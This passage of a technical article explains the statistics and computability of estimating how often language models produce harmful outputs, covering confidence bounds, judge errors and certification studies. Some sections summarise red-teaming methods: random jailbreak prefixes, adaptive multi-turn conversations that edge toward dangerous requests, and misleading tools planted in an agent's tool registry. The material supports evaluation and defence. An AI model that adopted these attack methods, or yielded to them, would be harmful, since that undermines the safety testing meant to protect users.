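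| Does it stop with probability 1? | $\Pi^0_2$ | Every tolerance is met after some number of steps |
| Is the average running time finite on every input? | $\Pi^0_3$ | Every input has its own ceiling |

A device that solved the halting problem could decide whether $p \le q$ with a single query, which would ask whether the simulation ever passes $q$. It could also confirm that an average running time is finite by testing one upper bound after another, but it could not confirm every true claim of almost-sure termination.

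### Counting outputs and sampling them

All these questions become decidable if the program must stop after a fixed number of steps. For a sampler, though, the exact answer requires listing every possible output. With 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100 steps, that list has about $10^{470}$ entries.

Sampling avoids the list. A tester runs the sampler $n$ times on the same prompt with fresh seeds, and uses the share of harmful outputs, $\hat p$, as an estimate of the harm probability $p$. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the estimate is off by a margin $a$ or more:

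$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge a) \le 2e^{-2na^2}$$

The derivation is short. Let $X_i$ be 1 if output $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. For any $s>0$, the event $\hat p \ge p + a$ is the same as $e^{s\sum (X_i-p)} \ge e^{sna}$. A positive quantity with mean $m$ reaches the value $v$ with probability at most $m/v$ (Markov's inequality). Because the runs are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so

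$$P(\hat p \ge p+a) \le e^{-sna}\left(\mathrm{E}\left[e^{s(X-p)}\right]\right)^n$$

Let $g(s) = \ln \mathrm{E}[e^{s(X-p)}]$. Both $g$ and its first derivative are zero at $s=0$. Its second derivative has the form $u(1-u)$ for some $u$ between 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4, so $g(s) \le s^2/8$. The bound becomes $e^{n(s^2/8 - sa)}$, which is smallest at $s=4a$, where it equals $e^{-2na^2}$. The same argument covers estimates that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

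To keep the error chance at $\delta$, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2a^2}$$

For a margin of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, this is $3.689/0.0002$, or 18,445 samples. The number of possible outputs doesn't appear in the formula, so a sampler with a limit of 10,000 tokens needs no more samples than one with a limit of 100, though each sample may take longer to generate. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million takes only about four times as many samples. But halving the margin also quadruples the number of samples, and a margin of one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion. For rare harms, exact binomial bounds need far fewer samples.

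The formula does not include the length limit either, but the method depends on it because the judge can label only finished runs. A tester could run the earlier program, which does harm at once on heads and otherwise waits for Q to halt, 18,445 times with a limit of a million steps per run. This would give a very good estimate of how often the program does harm within a million steps. But if about half the runs were still going at the end, the tester would have learned almost nothing about whether $p$ is 1/2 or 1. Likewise, testing an AI agent with no cap on its total number of steps measures only the harm it does before the tester stops watching.

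### Exact thresholds and approximate answers

If the threshold is 0.5 and the true harm probability is 0.5000001, no sample of practical size will show which side of the threshold the probability is on. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, treats the exact question and the approximate one very differently.

*Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Turing Machines* (Gill, 1977) defines several classes of problems that coin-tossing machines solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For a problem in PP, the machine outputs "yes" with probability above 1/2 if the correct answer is yes, and with probability at most 1/2 if it is no. For a problem in BPP, the machine gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 on every input.

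Repetition works for BPP because of the gap. If each run is wrong with probability at most 1/3, Hoeffding's inequality with $a = 1/6$ shows that the majority of 250 runs is wrong less than once in a million times. Whether a length-limited sampler does harm with probability above 1/2 is a PP question if the sampler and the judge are fast, because an algorithm can run the sampler once and answer "yes" if the judge labels the output harmful. But PP guarantees no gap, and the "yes" and "no" cases may differ by a single output out of $10^{470}$.

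A standard example is the problem of deciding whether any setting of 100 true-or-false variables makes a given logical formula true. A PP machine picks a random setting and outputs "yes" if it works. Otherwise, it outputs "yes" with probability 1/2. The overall probability of "yes" is exactly 1/2 if no setting works, and higher if any does. With one working setting, the excess is $2^{-101}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. Detecting it by repeated runs would take on the order of $10^{61}$ samples, far more than the $10^{30}$ steps needed to try every setting.

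This puzzle is as hard as any in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. PP therefore contains all of NP, as well as BPP (University of Oxford lecture slides, *A Brief Introduction to randomisation*, 2019). Few researchers expect every problem in PP to have a fast solution, but nobody has ruled it out.

Safety claims rarely need an exact threshold. No one would treat a model with a harm probability of 0.0199 differently from one with 0.0201. With a margin of error of 0.01, a tester can therefore require the estimate to be at most 0.01 and claim that $p$ is at most 0.02. For a fixed prompt, the length limit makes the exact answer computable in principle, and sampling gives an approximate answer with little computation.

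### Searching for a bad prompt

An attacker chooses the prompt, so a developer may want to know whether *any* prompt has a harm probability above the threshold. This adds a search over prompts to the counting problem. Researchers in automated planning encountered the same structure in the 1990s. Their programs look for a sequence of actions with uncertain effects that reaches a goal with high enough probability. The action sequence corresponds to the prompt because both are fixed before any random outcomes occur.

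In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk illustrate the problem with a sand castle. Digging a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. In a two-step plan, digging and then building reaches the goal with probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac14 = 0.375$. Trying to build twice without a moat gives $1 - (3/4)^2 = 0.4375$. Even in this small example, the better plan is not obvious without the arithmetic, and the number of plans doubles with each additional step.

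Littman and colleagues prove that when a short description covers a very large number of possible situations, checking whether a given plan exceeds the threshold is PP-complete. Finding out whether any plan of limited length exceeds it is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, the class of problems that a machine could solve by guessing a candidate and then checking it with a PP computation.

Sampling makes it easy to check a given prompt but does little to help find bad ones. Suppose a tester wants estimates for a million prompts, all within 0.01, with a total error chance $\delta$ of 0.05. Dividing $\delta$ by a million raises the number of samples per prompt only from 18,445 to about 87,500. But there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, too many to sample even once each. An attacker who finds a bad prompt can demonstrate it with a few thousand runs, but a developer has no comparable way to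 demonstrate that none exists.

The tester can avoid the search by drawing a fresh prompt at random from a stated distribution for each run. Again, 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the harm rate to within 0.01, but a prompt that almost never comes up in the distribution has almost no effect on that rate.

### Inputs of unlimited length

The search is at least finite when the prompt's length is limited, but without a limit the problem is undecidable, even for machines with a small, fixed memory.

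A *probabilistic finite automaton* has finitely many states. It reads its input one symbol at a time and picks its next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the current state. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any input makes it end in an accepting state with probability above a threshold $\lambda$. We can think of the input as a prompt and acceptance as harm. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) shows that no algorithm solves this problem for any fixed $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, even if there are only two input symbols and every transition probability is 0, 1/2 or 1.

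Writers usually credit the original theorem to a 1971 book by Azaria Paz. Rote traces it to a 1969 paper by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, whom Paz credited. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched an independent proof in 1989, and Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Condon published it in detail in 2003, in work on planning with no limit on plan length.

Condon and Lipton's proof also rules out approximate answers. It starts from a machine with two counters, each holding a whole number that the machine can raise by 1, lower by 1 or compare with zero. Such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm decides whether they halt. The proof builds an automaton that reads a supposed transcript of a halting run, in which blocks of repeated symbols represent the counter values. The automaton has a finite memory, so it can check everything except whether consecutive blocks have the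 right lengths, because the blocks may be too long to count.

The automaton compares the lengths of two blocks using four coins. It tosses a red coin twice for each symbol in the first block and an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second. It tosses a blue coin and a green coin once for each symbol in either block. A coin is "lucky" if it comes up heads every time. If the blocks have equal length, the automaton tosses all four coins equally often, so red or orange is exactly as likely to be lucky as blue or green. The automaton catches any difference in length that is not a multiple of 12 by counting in cycles of 12, so the coins only need to detect differences that are multiples of 12. For example, if the lengths are 10 and 22, it tosses the red coin 20 times and the blue and green coins 32 times each. Red is lucky with probability $2^{-20}$, at least 2,048 times the probability that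 blue or green is lucky. A lucky red or orange coin is therefore evidence that the lengths differ.

Most comparisons produce no lucky coin, so the input has to repeat the transcript a huge number of times. The automaton ignores every repetition except those in which all comparisons come out "same" or all come out "different". It accepts if an all-"same" repetition occurs before the tenth all-"different" one. If the machine halts, the automaton accepts some input with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, the automaton accepts no input with probability above 0.01. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts, none can distinguish automata that are almost always safe on every input from automata that almost always fail on some input.

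Rote estimates that a transcript of $m$ steps needs about $5 \cdot 4^{m^2}$ copies, or about $8 \times 10^{60}$ for ten steps. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect trouble from inputs of a realistic length. A language model with a limited context has finitely many prompts, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It could apply to an agent with a fixed memory that makes random choices while reading an unlimited stream of messages.

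For an automaton without coins, an algorithm can easily solve the emptiness problem by searching the diagram of states for a path to an accepting state. If a random automaton has no input, an algorithm can calculate its probability of reaching an accepting state by solving a set of linear equations. But when an automaton has both coin tosses and unlimited input, no algorithm can solve the emptiness problem in every case, so a fixed memory is not always enough to make a safety question decidable.

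### Noise that makes halting decidable

Randomness can also make a question easier to answer. In the machines of the 1956 theorem, coin tosses affect what the program does next but don't corrupt its stored data. Asarin and Collins, in *Noisy Turing Machines*, study a machine whose tape is corrupted before every step, when each symbol independently changes to a different one with a small probability $\nu$.

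For any fixed noise level above zero, an algorithm can decide whether such a machine halts with probability 1. Noise might change the symbol under the machine's head at any moment, so every transition from its current state is always possible. The algorithm can therefore ignore the tape and examine only the finite diagram of the machine's internal states. If the machine can reach a state from which no path leads to a halt, it may never halt. Otherwise, every state it can reach has a path to a halt of at most $k$ steps, where $k$ is the number of states, and noise will eventually cause the machine to follow such a path. When a machine halts with probability 1, the interval between $p_t$ and $1-h_t$ shrinks to zero, so its probability of accepting an input can be computed to any accuracy.

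The machine may take a long time to halt. For five states, two symbols and a noise level of one in a thousand, Asarin and Collins's argument guarantees only that the average number of steps before halting is at most $1.6 \times 10^{17}$, or about five years at a billion steps per second. The question becomes decidable because noise eventually ruins any long computation, so a noisy machine can't reliably simulate an ordinary program that runs forever. Language model agents usually keep their text and files on hardware that corrects such errors, so this result doesn't make questions about them easier.

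A similar argument does apply to a single reply. Without truncation, the softmax formula gives the end token a positive probability at every step. A model with a limited context has finitely many contexts, so this probability has a smallest value $c$ (assuming rounding never makes it zero). The reply then ends with probability 1, after at most $1/c$ tokens on average, even without a length limit. Top-k or top-p truncation can remove the end token, and the model may then repeat itself forever.

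As the noise level $\nu$ approaches zero, Asarin and Collins's machines become more powerful than ordinary ones. One of them runs a program on three copies of the tape and corrects errors by majority vote. A timer moves along a separate blank tape until it meets a symbol that noise has put there, which takes roughly $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ steps. The machine answers "halts" if the program finishes before the timer and "runs forever" if it doesn't. For every program, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the noise falls, because the timer runs longer. But nobody can tell whether the noise is low enough for a particular program, so the machine is not a usable test for halting.

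### Oracles that answer at random

The proofs that no perfect checker exists use a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. These proofs assume the checker gives a definite yes or no. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers what happens if the checker may answer at random.

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle takes a program $M$ and a number $q$, and reports whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $q$. $M$ may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above $q$ and "no" if it is below $q$. If the probability is exactly $q$, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

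Suppose $M$ queries the oracle about whether $M$ will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" with probability 1/2, $M$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that value the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

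Reflective oracles were developed for game theory. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because one player would always do better by switching. When each program instead queries a reflective oracle about which choice is more likely to win, the oracle's random answers make both play heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

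*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that a reflective oracle still doesn't solve the halting problem. Its definition of a reflective oracle, which *Reflective Oracles* introduced earlier, also covers programs that may run forever. If a program halts and outputs 1, the oracle must report that it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the program runs forever, the oracle may give any answer, including that one, so the answer doesn't show that the program halts.

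No program can compute a reflective oracle either. If one could, another program could calculate how likely the oracle is to say "yes" about it, without consulting the oracle, and then always do whatever the oracle is less likely to predict. Because that program would not act randomly, no outcome would have the probability of exactly 1/2 that lets the oracle avoid a contradiction. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to each answer without ever indicating how close they are. The questions that noisy machines can decide as the noise vanishes are also exactly those that a program can answer this way.

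A developer who used such an oracle as a safety checker would have to accept an approximation whose error is unknown. The approximation would also be an ordinary program, so a model that contained a copy could again predict its verdict and do the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* avoids this problem only by giving every program access to the same oracle, an assumption that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) finds hard to justify for agents in the real world.

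## Confidence bounds from repeated runs

A tester who runs a length-limited sampler 300 times on one prompt and gets no harmful output can't conclude that the harm probability $p$ is zero. The tester can conclude, with a known error chance, that $p$ is at most about 1 percent. An upper *confidence bound* is a rule that computes a number $U$ from the test results so that, whatever the true value of $p$,

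$$P(U \ge p) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the error chance, so $p$ is fixed and only $U$ varies between repetitions of the test.

### The bound from a clean test

If the runs are independent, all $n$ of them are harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. This probability falls as $p$ rises, and it equals $\delta$ when $p$ has the value

$$u = 1-\delta^{1/n}$$

After a clean test, the tester states that $p$ is at most $u$. If this is false, the probability of a clean test was below $\delta$. For large $n$, $u$ is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 2.996, so the bound is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

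$\delta$ limits the probability that a test gives a false bound, which is different from the probability that the model is unsafe. Suppose a company tests 1,000 models 300 times each, and every model has a harm probability of 2 percent. A model produces no harmful outputs, and so passes, with probability $0.98^{300} = 0.0023$, so about two models pass. The company then states with 95 percent confidence that each of these two has a harm probability of at most 1 percent, and both statements are false. The guarantee still holds, because only about 17 of the 1,000 tests give a false bound (mostly for models with one harmful output), and $\delta$ allows 50. The probability that a model is safe *given* its clean test also depends on how common safe models are, which can't be determined from 300 runs of one model.

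### The bound for any number of harmful outputs

If $k$ of the $n$ outputs are harmful, the bound is the value of $u$ at which a result of $k$ or fewer would have probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=\delta$$

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. With $k=0$ it gives the clean-test formula. With $k=1$ and large $n$, the equation becomes $(1+\lambda)e^{-\lambda}=\delta$, where $\lambda = nu$. For $\delta = 0.05$ the solution is $\lambda = 4.74$, so one harmful output raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

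| Runs | 95% bound, no harmful output | 95% bound, one harmful output | Harms per billion runs if $p$ equals the no-harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 58 million |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.6% | 9.9 million |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1 million |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 1,000 |

Three million runs sounds like a lot, but it is far fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of one in a million.

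A tester who also wants a lower bound can allocate half of $\delta$ to each bound. If no run produces a harmful output, the upper bound is then about $3.7/n$. The lower bound stays at zero until the first harmful output, which takes about $1/p$ runs on average. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7, so the lower bound was zero. The same prompt produced four harmful outputs at temperature 1.0.

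### From one run to a billion

A sampler with harm probability $p$ produces at least one harmful output in $N$ independent runs with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

and the expected number of harmful outputs is $Np$. At one in a million, a million runs have a 63 percent chance of at least one harm, and a billion runs produce about 1,000. The expected number is the same even if the runs are not independent, though the chance of at least one harm may differ.

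*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) applies this formula to repeated samples from one prompt. It finds that for the more safety-tuned models it tested, most of the risk came from prompts whose greedy output was harmless. *TRACE* (2026) derives a version for conversations that doesn't require the turns to be independent. If each turn has at least probability $p$ of harm when all earlier turns were harmless, the formula gives a lower bound on the chance of harm in a conversation of $N$ turns.

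The formula also gives the number of test runs needed to support a claim about deployment. Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the next $N$ runs have at least a 95 percent chance of all being harmless. Then $p$ must be at most about $0.051/N$. By the rule of three, the developer needs about $3N/0.051$ clean test runs, or roughly $58N$.

### Stopping when the result looks good

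A confidence bound assumes that the tester would have reported the result whatever it was. Suppose $p$ is exactly 1 percent. A batch of 300 runs then has a 4.9 percent chance of being clean. A tester who runs up to 20 batches and reports only a clean one has a 63 percent chance of stating a false bound, just below 1 percent.

Checking the bound after every run causes the same problem less visibly. The upper bound falls with each harmless output and jumps with each harmful one, so it reaches its low points just before harmful outputs. A tester who recalculates the Clopper-Pearson bound after every run and continues indefinitely will, with probability 1, eventually get a bound below the true rate of harmful outputs. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its mean.

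The simplest solution is to choose the number of runs in advance. Another is to plan $m$ checks and use an error chance of $\delta/m$ at each. A third, called an *anytime-valid* test, allows the tester to check after every run and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. To show that $p$ is below some threshold $p_0$, the tester chooses a smaller number $q$ before starting and keeps a score that begins at 1. Each harmless output multiplies the score by $(1-q)/(1-p_0)$, and each harmful one multiplies it by $q/p_0$. If $p$ equals $p_0$, the expected multiplier is

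$$(1-p_0)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}+p_0\cdot\frac{q}{p_0}=1$$

and if $p$ is greater than $p_0$, it is less than 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a score of this kind has a probability of at most $\delta$ of *ever* reaching $1/\delta$. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and claim that $p$ is below $p_0$ with an error chance of 5 percent.

For a threshold of 1 percent and $q=0$, the score reaches 20 after 299 harmless outputs, and a single harmful output sets it to zero permanently. This is equivalent to the clean test, so a tester who gives up at the first harmful output can safely check the results as they arrive. Setting $q$ to 0.5 percent allows the test to succeed even after harmful outputs. The score then takes 595 harmless outputs to reach 20, and each harmful output adds about 138 to that number.

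### Testing many properties at once

A safety evaluation may check for many harms, such as violence, fraud and privacy leaks. If each of $m$ bounds has an error chance of $\delta$, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as $m\delta$. The Bonferroni correction keeps this total at most $\delta$ by using an error chance of $\delta/m$ for each bound. The number of runs needed grows slowly with $m$. When no run fails and $\delta = 0.05$, testing 1,000 properties takes 3.3 times as many runs as testing one, and the same runs can be used for all of them.

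*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses this correction to certify rules for when a model should decline to answer. A rule has to keep two error rates low, one for questions that have no answer and one for wrong answers. Each rate gets an upper bound with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, for a total of 10 percent. One rule for Gemma 2 2B made no errors in 41 cases of the first kind and 6 errors in 22 cases of the second, which gave upper bounds of 7 and 47 percent. The second observed rate was 27 percent, but with so few cases its bound was just under the limit of 50 percent. Another rule, with 8 errors in 22 cases, had a bound of 56 percent and failed.

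Choosing the best of several candidates raises the same problem. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and publishes the bound for the one with the fewest harmful outputs, that version may have produced so few by chance. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* avoids this by choosing the thresholds on one set of questions and calculating the bounds on another.

Some researchers state that they omit the correction. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a million random samples for each of 50 harmful prompts to bound how often a defense detects them. Each bound has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the paper gives no joint guarantee for all 50. If the errors were independent and each had the full 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one false bound would be 39 percent.

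### Errors by the judge

All these bounds apply to the probability that the judge labels an output harmful. Let $f$ be the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags and $m$ the share of harmful outputs that it misses. The probability of a flag is then

$$\phi = (1-m)p+f(1-p)$$

Suppose the harm probability $p$ is one in a million, the judge catches every harmful output, and its false alarm rate $f$ is 0.001. In three million runs, the judge flags about 3,000 harmless outputs and 3 harmful ones. The number of false alarms varies by about 55 from one test to the next, so the 3 harmful outputs can't be detected from the total. The upper bound is still valid, but it is about 0.001, which is a thousand times too high. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms would help only if the tester knew $f$ to within about one in a million, which is as hard to establish as $p$ itself.

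In practice, people can fix this by reading the flagged outputs. Reviewing 3,000 texts is feasible, and if the reviewers are reliable, they will find the 3 harmful ones.

Missed harms make the stated bound too low. If the judge misses half of all harmful outputs, a clean test of 300 runs bounds the probability of flagged harm at 1 percent, but the probability of harm could be as high as 2 percent. If the judge misses a fraction $m$ of harmful outputs and the flag probability is at most $\phi$, the harm probability $p$ is at most $\phi/(1-m)$. The tester can estimate $m$ by giving the judge examples that people have already labeled harmful. If the judge catches 90 of 100, and a 5 percent error chance is split equally between the two estimates, then the judge catches at least 82.4 percent of harms and the flag probability is at most 1.22 percent, so $p$ is at most $1.22/0.824 = 1.48$ percent.

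This correction assumes that the examples resemble the harms the model produces. A judge that catches 90 percent of explicit threats may miss all those written in a language it handles poorly. Reading random unflagged outputs would reveal the missed harms if they were common, but not if they occurred once in a million outputs. A reader who checks 3,000 unflagged outputs and finds nothing harmful can rule out only a rate above one in a thousand.

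### Certificates for whole distributions of prompts

The same calculation gives a bound on the harm rate if each run uses a fresh prompt from a stated distribution. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has published several such methods, which it calls certification. Each method specifies a distribution of prompts and a judge, takes a fixed number of samples, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound or interval.

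*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMCert-B, which tests whether a model treats demographic groups differently. Each sample is a set of prompts that differ only in a demographic detail, such as the gender of the person they mention. The program puts the same random prefix before each prompt in the set, and a classifier compares the answers. One distribution of prefixes mixes instructions from known jailbreaks, which are texts that try to bypass a model's safety training. Each certificate uses 50 samples.

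On prompts about professions, 99.8 percent of GPT-4's results were unbiased without a prefix, and 99.9 percent were unbiased with the best-known jailbreak unchanged. With random mixtures of jailbreaks, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the probability of an unbiased result ran from 80 to 96 percent on average. A test with one fixed jailbreak would have missed this weakness. However, the classifier agreed with human judgments of bias in only 76 percent of cases. Two judges who disagree on 24 percent of results can report rates that differ by up to 24 percentage points. If the classifier and people disagreed that often on the certified prompts, people might put the rate as low as 56 percent or as high as 100 percent.

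In a second method, each sample is a whole conversation. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions related to each of 68 dangerous requests and linked questions with similar meanings. They drew 50 conversations from each of four distributions. In the first, the questions come in random order, sometimes with a jailbreak. The second follows links between related questions, and the third also follows links but ends with a question close to the dangerous request. The fourth adapts to the model's replies, tending to move closer to the request when the model answers and further away when it refuses. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table gives the median 95 percent intervals for the rate of harmful conversations about cybercrime.

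| Model | Random order | Related questions | Related, ending near the request | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

An interval of 0.0 to 7.1 percent means that none of the 50 sampled conversations was harmful, the best possible result for this sample size. The intervals are wide, but they clearly separate Nova Premier from DeepSeek-R1. A certificate also depends heavily on its distribution. For Claude Sonnet 4, the upper bound is 20.5 percent when questions come in random order, but an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals may succeed more than twice as often.

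Half of the paper's authors work at Amazon, which makes Nova Premier, and the paper attributes that model's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content. The medians also don't show the worst scenarios. The study calculated 1,632 intervals across 68 scenarios, four distributions and six models. Each interval has a 5 percent chance of error, so as many as 80 could be false. This hardly affects the medians, but a reader who singles out the most alarming scenario needs a corrected bound.

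Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested agents that choose software tools from a registry where anyone can publish. Their method, LLMCert-T, adds five misleading tools to a pool of 300 and replaces them over ten rounds in response to the agent's choices. In each round, a search program makes a shortlist of ten tools and a language model picks one. The agent passes a trial only if it chooses a suitable tool in all ten rounds. When the added tools had labels such as "[official]" but no real function, the upper bound on the pass rate was about 20 percent, based on 1,000 trials.

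This is an upper bound on *good* behavior, so it certifies that the agent is unreliable. Part of the result comes from the strict scoring, which fails a trial if the agent chooses wrongly in any of the ten rounds. An agent with an 84 percent chance of choosing correctly in each round, independently of the others, would pass only about 18 percent of trials. But this scoring is right for a harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of private data.

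These studies each needed their own testing code. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for writing such tests. A Lumos program picks elements of a scenario at random from a graph, turns them into a prompt, calls the model and the judge, and reports the verdict. The system runs the program a set number of times and calculates the confidence interval. To keep the runs independent, a judge that is a language model must start a new session each time, and no component may change during the test.

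In one application, the program generated simulated driving scenes and asked models that read images whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. The paper reports 200 scenes for each test. In clear weather, Qwen2-VL answered correctly 83.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 78 to 88 percent. In heavy rain, it answered correctly 6 percent of the time, with an interval of 3 to 10 percent. The clear-weather test may have used more than 200 scenes, because no whole number of answers out of 200 gives 83.2 percent, while 208 out of 250 does and also fits the interval. The models used greedy decoding, so the intervals describe variation between scenes, not between seeds.

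Decoding settings can greatly affect how often a model leaks private information. For 50 prompts per test, Chaudhary and colleagues calculated bounds on the probability that Qwen3 4B keeps an email address private, counting every output the model could generate. Across ten tests, these bounds averaged 52 to 76 percent. When they took one output per prompt with the default decoding settings, the interval was 94 to 99 percent. The paper's headline claim that the model has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing an address therefore applies to the full output distribution. A user with the default settings would see far fewer leaks.

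### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers knew about the limits of testing long before language models. Aviation authorities generally expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no feasible test could show that software meets this standard. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

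Butler and Finelli also considered combining several programs written by separate teams. If three programs each fail once in a thousand hours and their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But the teams may make similar mistakes, and a test sensitive enough to show that they don't would take as long as testing the combined system directly.

Short chatbot replies are easier to test than aircraft because each run takes seconds. The experiments in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* included at least 50 million samples and took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. At that rate, three billion samples would take about a week on a thousand processors. Judging the outputs would be harder, because a false-positive rate of 0.001 would leave people with about three million wrongly flagged outputs to read. Agents that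 work for hours on each task are harder to test than chatbots because, as with aircraft, each run takes so long.

Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument using Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as having a probability distribution that test results update. Suppose a tester begins with no idea of the failure rate $\lambda$ and gives all values equal weight. After $t$ hours without a failure, the updated distribution has density $te^{-\lambda t}$, and the probability of another $s$ hours without a failure is

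$$\int_0^\infty te^{-\lambda t}e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

When $s=t$, this is 1/2, so a system that has worked perfectly for a year has only an even chance of working perfectly for another.

The reply is that engineers rarely begin with no idea. They may have proofs about parts of the code, or a record of similar systems that worked. Reliability researchers, Strigini among them, later calculated how much such evidence adds to a test. Suppose it justifies 90 percent confidence, before any testing, that the probability of failure is zero or negligibly small. If the system then passes $n$ runs, the probability that it also passes the next $n$ is at least

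$$\min_{0\le y\le 1}\frac{0.9+0.1y^2}{0.9+0.1y}=0.974$$

where $y$ is the probability that a system from the other 10 percent passes $n$ runs. Taking the minimum over $y$ covers the worst case, so the tester needs no further assumptions about these faulty systems. The probability of passing never falls below 90 percent, however many more runs follow.

Nearly all of this improvement over an even chance comes from the initial 90 percent, which the test can't supply. Zero failures is a plausible hypothesis for software with a proof of correctness, but a language model without truncation always has some probability of producing any harmful output that fits within the length limit. The developer would need independent evidence that this probability is negligible, such as a long record of similar models that turned out to be safe. If that record covers only 20 models, all of them safe, the rule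 of three still gives an upper bound of about one in seven for the share of such models that are unsafe.

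## Estimating harms too rare to appear in a sample

If $n$ runs produce no harm, they show only that the harm probability is below about $3/n$, so ruling out a harm probability of one in ten million on a single prompt takes about 30 million runs. Several methods can estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs, or with none, but they rely on assumptions in place of the missing runs and don't provide a guarantee.

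A guarantee with error chance $\delta$ is valid whatever the true harm probability is. An estimate is close to the truth if its assumptions hold, but can be far off without anyone noticing if they don't. Some estimates are *unbiased*, meaning their average over many repetitions of the procedure equals the true value. However, an unbiased estimate can still be much too low almost every time, as long as it is occasionally much too high.

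### Sampling from a more harmful model

Physicists developed importance sampling around 1950 to calculate how much radiation gets through thick shielding. Applied to a language model, the method takes outputs from a second sampler, the *proposal*, which does harm more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the tested sampler gives the output $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the proposal does. The harm probability is

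$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,J(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,J(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over outputs of the proposal. The tester can therefore draw $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the proposal and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(y_i)\,J(y_i),\qquad w(y)=\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the tested sampler can. The method suits language models because a program can calculate both $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ by multiplying the token probabilities along the output.

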